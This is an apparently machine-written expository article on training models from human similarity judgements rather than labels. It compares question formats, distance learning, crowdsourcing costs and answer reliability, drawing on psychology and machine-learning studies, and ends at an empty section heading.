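# Learning from human similarity judgements instead of labels

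## What a similarity judgement is and how it differs from a label

A similarity judgement is a person's answer to a question about how alike two or more items are. The items can be anything people can compare, such as photographs, documents, faces or sounds. Psychologists have long collected these judgements to study how people perceive and organise things. Machine-learning researchers use them as training data, with labels or in place of labels.

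The more usual kind of answer is a label, which describes one item on its own, such as a class name ("dog") or a score (7 out of 10). For example, a collection of six photographs might have three of dogs (a grey greyhound, a brown spaniel and a brown terrier), two of cats (one grey and one ginger) and one of a red canoe. A person who labels the collection gives six answers: dog, dog, dog, cat, cat, canoe. One can instead ask about the 15 pairs that the photographs form.

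### The questions and their answers

The simplest judgement about a pair is a same-or-different judgement, in which a person decides whether the two items belong to the same group. If people group the photographs by the kind of thing they show, they judge four pairs to be "same" (three pairs of dogs and one pair of cats) and the other eleven to be "different".

In a triplet judgement, a person decides whether item a is more similar to b or to c. With a greyhound as a, a terrier as b and a canoe as c, nearly everyone would pick the terrier. The person only has to decide which resemblance is stronger, not whether a greyhound and a terrier are alike in any absolute sense. Schultz and Joachims, in *Learning a Distance Metric from Relative Comparisons*, give a good reason for using this weaker kind of answer. Suppose someone searches the web, opens two of the results and skips a third. We can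 reasonably infer that the two opened pages are closer to each other than to the skipped one, but not that the skipped page is dissimilar, because a page that ranked high in the results is probably still closer to the opened ones than most documents in the collection.

In an odd-one-out judgement, a person picks the item in a set of three that is least like the other two, which marks those two as the most similar pair. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* uses judgements of this form, each consisting of three objects and the pair that the person found most alike. If someone picks the canoe as the odd one out from the canoe, the greyhound and the grey cat, two triplet judgements follow: the greyhound is more similar to the cat than to the canoe, and the cat is more similar to the greyhound than to the canoe. The choice doesn't show which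 animal is more like the canoe. In *Towards Learning Image Similarity from General Triplet Labels*, Dondera calls the odd-one-out result an undirected triplet because no image serves as the reference. When the question does have a reference image, Dondera calls the answer a directed triplet.

Turning one odd-one-out answer into two triplet judgements assumes that the greyhound resembles the cat exactly as much as the cat resembles the greyhound, but people's judgements are not always symmetric. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people typically judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* that the odd-one-out task treats its comparisons as symmetric, and that models of tasks with a reference image should account for Tversky's asymmetry.

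In a grid question, a person sees one reference item and n others on one screen and picks the k most similar to the reference. Suppose a person sees the greyhound with the other five photographs around it and picks the spaniel and the terrier. Each of those two is then judged more similar to the greyhound than each of the three left over, which gives six triplet judgements. The answer does not show which of the two is more similar to the greyhound. All these answers are about similarity, whereas a preference judgement is about which of two items is better.

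### What labels settle and what they leave open

Anyone who has the six labels can work out all 15 same-or-different judgements without asking a person. Researchers often do this. Hsu, Lv and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Classification without Multi-class Labels*, computed the pair answers for their supervised experiments from existing class labels. Wagstaff and Cardie (2000), in *Clustering with Instance-level Constraints*, drew two items at random and recorded whether their labels matched. Much of the evidence on learning from pairs therefore uses answers derived from labels, not given by people comparing pairs, and these answers include none of the hesitation people might show if asked directly.

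Similarity judgements alone can't recover the labels, because they don't include the class names. The 15 answers together sort the six photographs into groups of three, two and one, but they would stay the same if the words "dog" and "cat" were swapped throughout. If we know the three names but not which group each belongs to, six assignments fit equally well. Hsu and colleagues describe this as losing the mapping between a classifier's outputs and the classes they stand for, and they restore it with some labelled data. Three labels, one from each group, would be enough for the six photographs.

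Not all 15 answers are needed, because some imply others. If the greyhound goes with the spaniel and the spaniel goes with the terrier, then the greyhound goes with the terrier. Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001) point out in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge* that "different" answers also carry over when combined with "same" answers. If the greyhound goes with the spaniel and the spaniel is different from a cat, then the greyhound is different from that cat too. Three well-chosen "same" answers and three "different" ones, between one dog, one cat and the canoe, imply the other nine, but nobody knows in advance which six to ask for.

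Errors also count differently when the answers are about pairs. Wagstaff and Cardie treat any grouping of n items as n(n−1)/2 decisions about pairs and measure accuracy as the share of them that are right. Mislabelling one photograph can therefore make several decisions wrong. Putting the canoe in with the cats makes two of the 15 wrong, while putting the terrier in with the cats makes four wrong, because it separates the terrier from two dogs and groups it with two cats. Lazy answers can also score well on this measure. Someone who declares every photograph different from every other is right about 11 of the 15 pairs, or 73 per cent.

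Labels determine the answer to a triplet question only when exactly one of the two alternatives shares the reference's label, which is true of 26 of the 60 possible questions about the six photographs. They don't determine whether the greyhound is more like the spaniel or the terrier, or whether it is more like the ginger cat or the canoe. Dondera shows the same gap in real collections. In a standard set of bird photographs, two birds with the same colour pattern count as different because they belong to different species. A triplet judgement, by contrast, can record that two grey cats are more alike than either is to an orange one.

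Similarity judgements differ most from labels when every item has its own name. THINGS, a collection built by psychologists, covers 1,854 kinds of object. Going by names alone, the objects in each of its roughly 1.7 million pairs are just "different", so a dog is no closer to a wolf than to a spoon. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) draws on 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about the same objects, which provide the similarity information missing from the names.

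For each photograph, a complete and consistent set of triplet judgements ranks the other five by closeness, but it doesn't show where a group ends. The greyhound may be closer to the cat than to the canoe whether the groups are "dogs" and "cats" or "animals" and "boats".

### What each question asks of the person

To label the photographs, people all need to know an agreed vocabulary. If one person writes "spaniel" and another "dog", their labels conflict even though they saw the same thing. Hsu and colleagues add that labelling requires knowing all the classes beforehand, and that a non-expert may find it easier to tell whether two items belong to the same class than to name the class. This is plausible, since most people could match two photographs of an unfamiliar beetle without being able to name it. But they offer it as a motive for their method, and experiments that convert existing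 labels into similarity judgements cannot test it.

A same-or-different question still has part of the vocabulary problem, though less obviously, because the people answering have to use the same level of detail. The greyhound and the terrier are both dogs but different breeds, so one person could answer "same" and another "different". A triplet question depends less on this, because the greyhound is closer to the terrier than to the canoe at either level.

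Every similarity question requires a shared sense of the respect in which to compare the items. The greyhound is more like the spaniel in species but more like the grey cat in colour. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that "similar" means nothing until someone states in what respect. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) take this objection seriously and collect evidence that the respect people use shifts. People rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets. Novices sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by underlying principle. Small children match objects by shape more often when they hear "Can you find another wug?", with a made-up noun, than when they hear "Can you find another one?".

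Medin and colleagues still consider similarity a meaningful notion. They argue that the act of comparing two things systematically brings out certain respects in which to compare them, and they cite fairly good agreement between people's similarity ratings. That is a reason to expect usable answers from an open question, although people may still have interpreted the question differently.

Researchers can be surer what a similarity judgement is based on if they tell people which kind of similarity to consider. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, showed separate groups of students sets of three objects. One group chose the two most similar in appearance, another the two most similar in concept (use and function, for instance), and a third the two most likely to appear together in the real world. One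 practice example was a parrot, a chick and a tractor. The parrot and the chick are both birds, but the correct pair for the third group was the chick and the tractor, since both belong on a farm. Zhang, Maji and Tomioka (2015), in *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons*, show a bird whose head resembles that of a second bird and whose back resembles that of a third. They argue that naming the part to compare makes the question easier and the answers less noisy.

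Context can change the respect in which people compare things, even without instructions. Born and colleagues describe three pictures, of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, which leaves two vehicles. People who saw the three pictures beside one of a deer picked the canoe, which leaves two pictures with animals in them.

### Embeddings and distances

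To compute with any of these answers, researchers usually build an embedding, which assigns each item a point in space so that less similar items are farther apart. Drawn on paper, an embedding of the six photographs would have the three dogs close together, the cats a little way off and the canoe in a far corner.

A distance assigns a number to every pair of items. Schultz and Joachims list the usual conditions: an item is at distance zero from itself, no distance is negative, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. Tversky's asymmetric answers violate the symmetry condition, so any embedding that uses such a distance will lose the asymmetry.

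Suppose someone scores the animals from 0 to 10 on two features, greyness of coat and length of snout, and gives the greyhound (9, 10), the spaniel (1, 4) and the grey cat (9, 1). The straight-line distance between two animals is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each feature. The greyhound and the spaniel differ by 8 and 6, so their distance is √(64 + 36) = 10. The greyhound and the cat differ by 0 and 9, so their distance is 9. The greyhound is therefore closer to the cat than to the spaniel, although someone comparing by species would judge the two dogs more similar.

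A Mahalanobis distance can repair this. For items with feature lists x and y it is √((x−y)ᵀM(x−y)), where the matrix M, a square table of numbers, weights and mixes the features. With two features, and differences d₁ and d₂ between the items, the formula becomes

√(m₁₁d₁² + 2m₁₂d₁d₂ + m₂₂d₂²).

If m₁₁ is ¼, m₂₂ is 1 and m₁₂ is 0, the squared difference in greyness counts for a quarter of what it did. The distance from greyhound to spaniel falls to √(16 + 36), about 7.2, while the distance from greyhound to cat stays at 9, so the spaniel is now closer to the greyhound than the cat is. The entry m₁₂ weights the product of the two feature differences. Raising it to ¼ increases the greyhound–spaniel distance to √76, about 8.7, because those two differ in the same direction on both features. The distance to the cat stays at 9 because one of its differences is zero.

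M must be positive semidefinite, meaning that the number under the root is never negative. That number can be zero for two different animals. If only greyness counted, the greyhound and the grey cat would be at distance 0, which is why Schultz and Joachims call the distance a pseudo-metric.

Learning a distance from people then means searching for an M that puts the greyhound nearer to the spaniel than to the cat whenever people judged it so. Zhang and colleagues set the problem up this way and add a variant for items that come with no features. Each item gets its own coordinate, so six photographs need a six-by-six matrix, and the M that fits the comparisons amounts to a map of the items. This map is an ordinal embedding, meaning that it is fitted only to answers about which distances are larger, without any description of the items. It cannot place a seventh photograph, whereas an M over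 greyness and snout length can place a new animal once someone has scored it on those features.

Each matrix M encodes similarity in one respect, so comparing by colour needs a different M from comparing by species. Born and colleagues go further by letting the matrix change with the picture that supplies the context.

### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists were the first to work from similarity judgements. Torgerson (1952), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, derived distances from judgements on stimuli taken three at a time. These distances were all off by the same unknown constant, so he estimated it, then found how many dimensions a space needed to hold the results. According to Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, Roger Shepard then wrote a program at Bell Laboratories that used only the rank order of the similarities. It moved points around until the order of the distances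 between them matched the rank order as closely as possible. The program first converged on 17 March 1961. In 1964 his colleague Joseph Kruskal turned the procedure into a statistical fitting problem, with an explicit measure of how poorly the arrangement of points fits the data.

Computer scientists came to similarity from clustering, the automatic sorting of items into groups. Wagstaff and Cardie introduced must-link constraints, which tell a clustering program to put two items in the same group, and cannot-link constraints, which tell it to keep two items apart. These are same-or-different judgements, but they do not have to come from a person judging a pair. In their 2001 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues used GPS positions of cars to find the lanes of a road. They derived the constraints from two assumptions, that points from a car that does not change lanes belong to the same lane, and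 that points at least four metres apart across the road belong to different lanes. Adding the constraints raised average agreement with the true lanes from 58.0 to 98.6 per cent over 20 stretches of road.

In *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002) learned a distance from pairs of examples marked "similar" or "not similar". They observed that the same data can be clustered in many plausible ways, and that a user who disliked the result could only adjust the distance by hand. Schultz and Joachims then replaced the marked pairs with relative comparisons, of the form "A is closer to B than to C". From one collection of university web pages, they learned one distance that grouped pages by university and another that grouped them by topic. A third distance placed student pages nearer to faculty pages than to course pages,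 which a list of similar and dissimilar pairs cannot express.

### When people turn to similarity

Some collections have no fixed classes. Wagstaff and Cardie mention the task of deciding which noun phrases in a text refer to the same thing. Every new text has its own people and objects, so no one could list the classes beforehand, but a reader can still tell that "the senator" and "she" are the same person. In other collections, the classes exist but are too numerous or too fine-grained for the available people to name reliably.

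Similarity judgements can also capture qualities that people recognise but cannot put into words, such as a resemblance between two faces that a pixel count would not reveal. *AlignFace* (2026) asked participants "which face is more similar to the reference", and in a second study asked the same question about one of 20 facial attributes at a time. Dondera uses a set of 100 food photographs with no classes and 189,000 triplets about which dishes are alike. *Semi-supervised Kernel Metric Learning Using Relative Comparisons* (Amid, Gionis and Ukkonen, 2016) describes relative comparisons as a source of information that the items' features do not directly express.

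## Ways of asking about similarity and what each costs

A collection of n items has n(n−1)/2 pairs. There are n ways to choose the reference item in a triplet question and (n−1)(n−2)/2 ways to choose the two alternatives, which makes n(n−1)(n−2)/2 possible questions. For 100 items, that is 4,950 pairs and 485,100 triplet questions, compared with 100 labels. Doubling the collection doubles the number of labels, roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and increases the number of triplet questions about eightfold.

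Researchers therefore ask only some of the questions, or show more items on each screen so that one answer covers several questions. How much time the extra items save depends on how long people take to answer each screen and how much information the answer adds.

### Questions about two or three items

The simplest format is to ask people whether two items are the same or different. Their answer doesn't show how alike the items are, though the time they take to answer may give a hint. In *A comparison of tasks for constructing the category space of natural scenes*, 218 people decided whether two scenes shown side by side belonged to the same category, and the researchers inferred similarity from the response times.

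Switching to a cheaper task format may change which kind of similarity a researcher measures. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, with 100 online participants for each. For images of natural objects, response-time tasks captured mainly visual features and sorting tasks mainly meaning, while tasks in which people chose between items captured both. The differences were smaller for abstract stimuli.

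Numerical ratings record degrees of similarity directly. A person sees two items and rates them, often from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). In *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, Verheyen, White and Storms (2020) timed students as they rated photographs of birds, vehicles, vegetables and sports. Rating all 120 pairs of 16 items took just over seven minutes, or about 3.7 seconds a pair. Rating all 496 pairs of 32 birds took about 23 minutes. Many students complained about the length, and some said they lost concentration. When each student rated only a random half of the pairs, the time fell by nearly half and the average ratings became slightly less reliable.

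Raters also need to use the scale consistently. Someone who gives the first pair an 8 may later see a much more similar pair and have almost no room left above it. Verheyen and colleagues kept all the items on the screen and highlighted the current pair, so that people could see the whole range. Li, Malave and colleagues (2016, *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments*) showed people all the faces beforehand and asked them to think about the most similar and most dissimilar ones.

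A triplet question needs no rating scale, because the person only picks one of two alternatives. The drawback is that each answer covers only one of a very large number of possible questions.

An odd-one-out answer settles two of the three triplet questions about three items. There are a third as many sets of three as triplet questions, or 161,700 for 100 items. Sets of three still outnumber pairs in any collection of more than five items. Li and colleagues needed 21 questions to cover every pair of seven faces and 35 to cover every set of three. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about them cover at most 0.44 per cent.

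### Questions about many items at once

A grid question in which a person picks the k of n items most similar to a reference item yields k(n−k) triplet judgements, one for each pair of a picked and an unpicked item. Picking 4 of 16 yields 48 judgements, but the person has to look at 17 pictures, including the reference, and make four choices.

People can also rank all the items on the screen by their similarity to the reference. This shows the order of the closest items, which a grid question does not. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) asked more than 7,000 people a total of 192,000 questions about food photographs. Each question involved ranking either two or four photographs against a reference. In a separate test with up to nine photographs to rank, answering times rose modestly up to six and much more steeply beyond that.

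In a sorting task, people group items without comparing them to a reference item. In *Toward Semantic Image Similarity from Crowdsourced Clustering*, Kleiman, Goldberg and colleagues had people drag 20 images on a screen into four bins. Two images in the same bin count as closer to each other than either is to an image in another bin. About 60 people completed 547 of these screens, which covered a collection of 910 film posters.

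In free sorting, people group items into as many piles as they like. Each person's sort records only whether two items share a pile, so degrees of similarity appear only after averaging over many people. Hierarchical sorting captures degrees of similarity from each person. People merge the two most similar items, then the next most similar pair of items or groups, and so on. The earlier two items end up in the same group, the more similar they are taken to be.

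In *Comparison of Methods for Collecting and Modeling Dissimilarity Data* (2011), Giordano, Guastavino and colleagues timed both kinds of sorting against ratings, using 20 sounds and a separate group of 20 people for each condition. With recognisable sounds from living things, rating all 190 pairs took 33 minutes on average, hierarchical sorting took 26 and free sorting took 15. Free sorting was faster mostly because people played each sound about six times instead of 23. Sorting saved much less time with short synthetic tones, for which ratings took 21 minutes and either kind of sorting took about 17. Giordano and colleagues found that sorting gave considerably less reliable and less accurate data than ratings, and advise using it only when strictly necessary.

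Spatial arrangement captures degrees of similarity without numerical ratings. Goldstone (1994), in *An efficient method for obtaining similarity data*, had people drag items on a computer screen until the more similar ones were closer together. Moving one item changes its distance to all the others, so for n items, slightly more than n movements give all n(n−1)/2 distances.

Verheyen and colleagues found that arranging items was faster than rating pairs, but people's arrangements differed more than their ratings did. Arranging 16 items took about three minutes, less than half as long as rating the pairs, and arranging 32 birds took seven minutes instead of 23. For 16 items, they estimate that matching the reliability of 24 people rating would take about 84 people arranging. Multiplying people by minutes gives about 4.4 hours of arranging against 3.0 hours of rating. For 24 vehicles the totals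 are 7.7 and 4.9 hours, and for 32 birds they are equal, at 9.2 hours. So arranging saves each participant time even with 16 items, but a researcher who needs reliable averages would save total time only with larger sets than these. Most participants also found arranging more pleasant and less tiring.

A flat screen also limits what one person can express, so someone who wants to arrange animals by size, habitat and diet can show only two of the three. Averaging over many people can recover some of the missing information, because different people choose different features. Richie, White and colleagues tested the method on eight categories of 20 to 30 words each, and defend its use for word meanings in *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures*.

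Another remedy is to have each person arrange several overlapping subsets. *Inverse MDS* checks this against ordinary pair judgements for 12 shapes and finds that the results correlate. Verheyen and colleagues had people arrange six half-sets of the 32 birds. This took about 12 minutes and was as reliable as rating half the pairs, which took 13. Most participants found rating easier than arranging the six half-sets.

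Large image collections rely on arrangement because they have so many pairs. For *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, people arranged 36 images per screen, which makes 630 pairs, and were told to ignore what the objects were and judge only how they looked. But distances from different screens may not be comparable. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* points out that people who arrange only apples will probably spread them across the whole screen, even if the apples look much alike, so the distances can't show whether two apples are more alike than two backpacks. *SOLID*, a database of 3,498 images in 201 sets, puts the sets on a common scale by adding ratings of sample pairs from every set.

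### How much one answer can settle

Counting the triplet judgements that follow from an answer exaggerates how much information a screen showing many items provides. For example, a grid that asks for two of four items yields four triplet judgements. Four separate triplet answers could come out in 16 ways, but there are only six ways to pick two items from four, so the four judgements repeat much of the same information.

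The number of possible answers to a question limits how much information a person's answer can convey. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from N possibilities conveys at most log₂ N bits. It conveys less if some answers are more likely than others, or if people answer carelessly.

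| Question | Possible answers | Most it can convey, in bits | Triplet judgements that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different, one pair | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating of one pair from 1 to 9 | 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Triplet | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd one out of three | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Ranking of 6 items against a reference | 720 | 9.5 | 15 |
| Grid, 4 of 16 | 1,820 | 10.8 | 48 |
| Sorting of 20 items into 4 piles | about 45 billion | 35.4 | 1,200 if the piles are equal |

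The ranking and the grid can convey similar amounts of information, although the grid yields three times as many triplet judgements. The gap between the number of judgements and the information they convey is largest for sorting. In a simulation by Kleiman and colleagues, 1,200 sorting screens did about as well as 84,000 single triplets. Each screen was therefore equivalent to about 70 single triplets, far fewer than the 1,200 triplet judgements it can yield. A screen can convey only 35 bits, less than one bit for each of those 70 triplets, so many of the single triplets must have been redundant. The program also chose images for each screen that it already estimated to be similar, and some of the advantage may come from that choice rather than the sorting.

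### The food-image experiment

In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) measured how much money grid questions save. They first simulated workers who always answered correctly. Grids gave a worse embedding than the same number of randomly chosen triplets, but a much better one for the same number of screens. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare 100 photographs of food.

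Wilber and colleagues showed workers one dish beside a grid of 4, 8, 12 or 16 others and asked them to mark the one, two or four that "taste most similar". They paid one cent per screen. A fifth of the answers were to catch questions meant to expose careless workers, and the results were good enough that the researchers didn't discard anyone.

In total, they collected 14,088 grids for $158.30, which yielded 189,519 different triplets, or 39 per cent of the 485,100 possible ones. They estimate that collecting the same number of triplets one at a time would have cost $2,627.63, including Amazon's commission and the catch questions.

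To compare quality, they fitted a reference embedding to the triplets from all the grids together. They then fitted embeddings to smaller batches of answers and counted how many of the reference's triplets each embedding got wrong. Guessing would get half wrong. The table shows their results for $1 of answers, which bought 100 screens. The last column shows what those screens would have cost if every worker had earned $6 an hour.

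| Grid | Triplets per screen | Error at $1 | Median seconds per screen | Hourly wage at 1 cent a screen | 100 screens at $6 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 0.468 | 3.57 | $10.09 | $0.60 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 0.369 | 3.45 | $10.45 | $0.58 |
| 1 of 8 | 7 | 0.400 | 3.04 | $11.85 | $0.51 |
| 2 of 8 | 12 | 0.311 | 5.79 | $6.22 | $0.97 |
| 4 of 8 | 16 | 0.273 | 7.65 | $4.71 | $1.28 |
| 1 of 12 | 11 | 0.406 | 4.17 | $8.64 | $0.70 |
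| 2 of 12 | 20 | 0.294 | 6.78 | $5.31 | $1.13 |
| 4 of 12 | 32 | 0.235 | 8.67 | $4.15 | $1.45 |
| 1 of 16 | 15 | 0.413 | 6.72 | $5.36 | $1.12 |
| 2 of 16 | 28 | 0.278 | 8.84 | $4.07 | $1.47 |
| 4 of 16 | 48 | 0.231 | 9.59 | $3.76 | $1.60 |
| Random single triplets | 1 | 0.477 | not timed | not timed | not timed |
| Adaptively chosen triplets | 1 | 0.403 | not timed | not timed | not timed |

Grids in which people picked 4 of 16 items gave the lowest error. An embedding from these grids cost $0.75, while one of similar quality from random single triplets cost $5.00. One grid therefore gave about as much information as 6.7 random triplets. That is far fewer than the 48 triplets each grid produces, but it fits within the grid's limit of 10.8 bits, since a triplet answer carries at most one bit.

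The number of triplets per screen is a poor guide to quality. Picking 2 of 4 yields only four triplets, yet it gave a lower error than picking 1 of 16, which yields 15 and takes almost twice as long. All 15 triplets contain the chosen dish, so they give no information about how the other 15 dishes compare with one another.

The last two rows of the table compare random triplets with those chosen by Crowd Kernel Learning, an algorithm that picks each new triplet for how much information its answer is likely to add. Wilber and colleagues write that it did not outperform random sampling, but their table shows an error of 0.403 for Crowd Kernel Learning and 0.477 for random sampling. At $1, choosing triplets this way reduced the error, though much less than switching to large grids did.

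### Whether the saving holds up

The prices in this experiment don't reflect differences in working time. Workers who picked 4 of 16 earned $3.76 an hour, while those who picked 1 of 4 earned $10.09. Wilber and colleagues advise designing tasks that pay at least $6 an hour, but their best grid, at one cent a screen, paid well below that.

Paying the same hourly wage for both tasks reduces the saving from grids. Wilber and colleagues didn't time single triplets, but the closest task they timed, picking 1 of 4, took 3.57 seconds. If a single triplet takes that long, then at $6 an hour the triplet embedding would cost $2.97 instead of $5.00, and the grid embedding $1.20 instead of $0.75. The grids would be about 2.5 times cheaper, instead of nearly seven times.

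A single triplet has fewer pictures than any of the grids, so people may answer it faster. But they would have to answer in about 1.4 seconds to eliminate the saving from large grids, and the fastest worker in the experiment averaged 2.1 seconds a screen when picking 1 of 8. Large grids therefore probably save money at a fair wage, though the size of the saving depends on how long people take to answer a single triplet, which nobody measured in this experiment.

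The advantage in the published totals shrinks in the same way. Even if each of the 14,088 grids had taken 9.59 seconds, they would have needed about 38 hours. At 3.57 seconds each, 189,519 single triplets would need 188 hours. The grids are therefore at least five times as efficient per triplet, while the published totals suggest 17 times. Triplets from the same grid also partly repeat one another, so comparing the methods at equal quality is more useful.

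Wilber and colleagues also estimate that they could have collected all 485,100 triplets for about $140 by using grids of 16. This assumes that no two grids yield the same triplet. If the grids were drawn at random, repeats would leave more than a third of the triplets uncollected at that price.

At an equal wage, picking 4 from a grid of 12 is about as good value as picking 4 from a grid of 16, because it gave almost the same error and took 10 per cent less time. The table doesn't show whether the smaller grids would match the larger ones for the same amount of work, because it gives their error after 100 screens.

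Canal and colleagues compared formats by answering time. For the same total time, embeddings fitted to rankings of four photographs predicted 1,200 held-out triplet answers better than embeddings fitted to rankings of two, which are ordinary triplets. This supports asking people to rank more photographs at once, at least up to the modest numbers they tested.

The baseline in the food experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because no worker answered the random triplets. Wilber and colleagues took the answers from the reference embedding instead. Those answers never contradict the reference, whereas a real person's sometimes would, and this favours the single triplets. But they had also built the reference partly from the grids they tested against it, which favours the grids. Wilber and colleagues expect little bias because they had collected 39 per cent of all triplets, but that doesn't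 show which effect is larger.

Grids also cover the items unevenly. Among 59,520 triplets from the 4-of-16 grids, each dish appeared about 1,785 times on average, with a standard deviation of 187, compared with 35.5 for triplets drawn one at a time. Wilber and colleagues attribute this to some dishes being picked as similar more often than others, and warn that an embedding may therefore place some items less accurately.

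Chance alone may explain why some dishes appear more often than others. One screen adds 48 appearances for its reference dish, 12 for each dish the worker picks and 4 for each of the rest. If every dish were equally likely to fill each role, 1,240 such screens would give a standard deviation of about 188, almost exactly what they found. Most of that spread arises because some dishes happen to be the reference more often. A researcher could roughly halve it at no extra cost by making every item the reference equally often.

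### Time per item compared with labelling

The 100 largest grids took about 16 minutes, or 9.6 seconds for each of the 100 photographs, and the resulting embedding was still wrong on 23 per cent of the reference's triplets. In the experiments by Verheyen and colleagues, rating every pair took each student 28 seconds per item with 16 items and 43 with 32. Arranging the items took 12 seconds per item with 16 items and 13 with 32. Labelling items one by one takes about the same time per item however large the collection is.

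None of these experiments timed people labelling the same items, so we don't know how many labels the same money would have bought. For the food photographs, one label per photograph would be cheaper than the best grids in the experiment if people could name a dish in less than 9.6 seconds, but the names would not show which dishes taste alike.

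## What people can answer reliably

Researchers can check the reliability of similarity judgements by asking one person the same question twice, comparing different people's answers to it or, if the question has a correct answer, counting the mistakes. These checks can give quite different results, because a person may answer the same way every time and still disagree with everyone else.

Many researchers believe that people compare things more reliably than they rate them. Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, give this as a reason for using triplet questions and cite four works in support. One of them, *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005), is about a rather different task.

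### What the sources of the claim measured

Stewart and colleagues studied absolute identification, in which a person hears or sees one item at a time and gives its number in a series, such as ten tones that differ only in pitch, numbered from lowest to highest. People are bad at this, even though they can distinguish two neighbouring tones almost perfectly when they hear only those two. In the experiments they review, people's answers conveyed at most about 2.3 bits of information about a tone's pitch, equivalent to identifying five tones perfectly. The limit was 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution (about three levels) and between 2.4 and 3.0 bits for the length of a line (five to eight levels). Adding more tones hardly raises the limit, and neither does spacing them farther apart once people can tell neighbouring tones apart.

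The "relative judgment" in the title is the theory that people number a tone by judging how much higher or lower it is than the last one, whose number the experimenter has just told them. According to the theory, they don't remember what tone 6 sounds like. The evidence therefore concerns naming single items on one dimension, not judging how alike two things are. It does show that people are much better at telling two items apart than at numbering them. But answering a triplet question takes more than that, because the person has to compare two differences, often between items that vary in many ways.

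Psychologists also dispute the theory. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, showed people one line at a time and asked how many steps longer or shorter it was than the previous line. People did poorly, and their mistakes followed a different pattern from those people make when they simply number the lines. In another task, people had to find which of eight surrounding lines matched a central line in length. They were more accurate than when they numbered lines from memory, but far from perfect. Guest and colleagues conclude that people number lines by comparing them with remembered examples. The study shows that people can find some relative judgements difficult, but it doesn't show that triplet questions are hard, because those don't require people to remember the previous screen or put a number on a difference.

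In 2014, Demiralp and colleagues compared several formats for collecting similarity judgements. According to Li and colleagues' summary, relative judgements can be more consistent than pair ratings. This is direct evidence about similarity judgements, but it doesn't establish that people are generally better at comparing than rating.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same items

Li and colleagues compared the two formats using seven faces and 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People rated each of the 21 pairs of faces from 1 to 9. For each of the 35 sets of three, they also chose the most similar pair, which amounts to an odd-one-out judgement. Every question came up four times, in random order. Extra questions showed identical faces to catch people who weren't paying attention, and the researchers removed two people from the data.

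To compare the formats, the researchers converted the ratings into choices. If someone rated faces A and B at 7, A and C at 4, and B and C at 3, the researchers counted this as choosing A and B as the most similar pair. The conversion discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings, which are the main advantage of asking for a rating.

People repeated their own answers about equally often for odd-one-out questions and ratings, with a slight advantage for the odd-one-out questions. Different people agreed with each other significantly more in their ratings. But consistency alone is a poor measure, because someone who presses the same key every time is perfectly consistent and gives the researcher no information. Li and colleagues therefore used a simple statistical model to estimate how much each answer reduced the uncertainty about what people would choose. Four rounds of odd-one-out questions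 were significantly more informative than four rounds of ratings for a single person, but the two formats were about equally informative when answers were pooled across people.

A rating from 1 to 9 can convey up to 3.2 bits, twice as much as an odd-one-out choice, but noise in a single person's ratings can cancel this advantage. When ratings are converted into odd-one-out choices, each choice depends on three ratings, and an error in any of them can change it. Each pair belongs to five of the sets of three, so one careless rating can change up to five converted choices.

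Pooling many people's answers averages out much of this noise. With pooled answers, 21 ratings questions did as well as 35 odd-one-out questions, even without the sizes of the gaps. Ratings may therefore give more information per question when a researcher wants a crowd's average view, while odd-one-out questions seem better for learning one person's view. Li and colleagues give similar advice but warn that their model is very simple, because it treats every set of three as unrelated to the others although the sets share faces.

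In the same study, the model's predictions stopped improving after about two answers from the same person, or answers from about five people. They were wrong about 23 per cent of the time when the model used a person's own earlier answers, and 32 per cent when it used other people's. Guessing would be wrong 67 per cent of the time. The lower error with a person's own answers suggests that people differ in lasting ways, beyond the noise in their answers.

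Mundnich and colleagues compared slider ratings with similarity judgements on a question with a correct answer. In an earlier experiment, nine people had watched a video of a green screen and moved a slider to match the changing intensity of the green. For the new experiment, 170 online workers saw triplets of still frames from the same video and judged which of two shades was closer to a reference shade. The researchers reconstructed the intensity over time from each set of answers. The reconstruction from triplets correlated with the true intensity at 0.975, compared with 0.906 for the better of two slider-based methods. For a second video, the correlations were 0.971 for triplets and 0.975 for the better slider method.

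Comparisons did clearly better than slider ratings on one video and about equally well on the other, but they cost far more. The first video needed 47,052 triplet answers, or about $940 at two cents each, while the slider ratings took 40 minutes in total from nine people who each watched it once. People using the slider also had to react in real time, and they often lagged behind the screen or overshot. A fairer test of rating would let people rate still frames at their own pace.

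### Same-or-different questions when people know the classes

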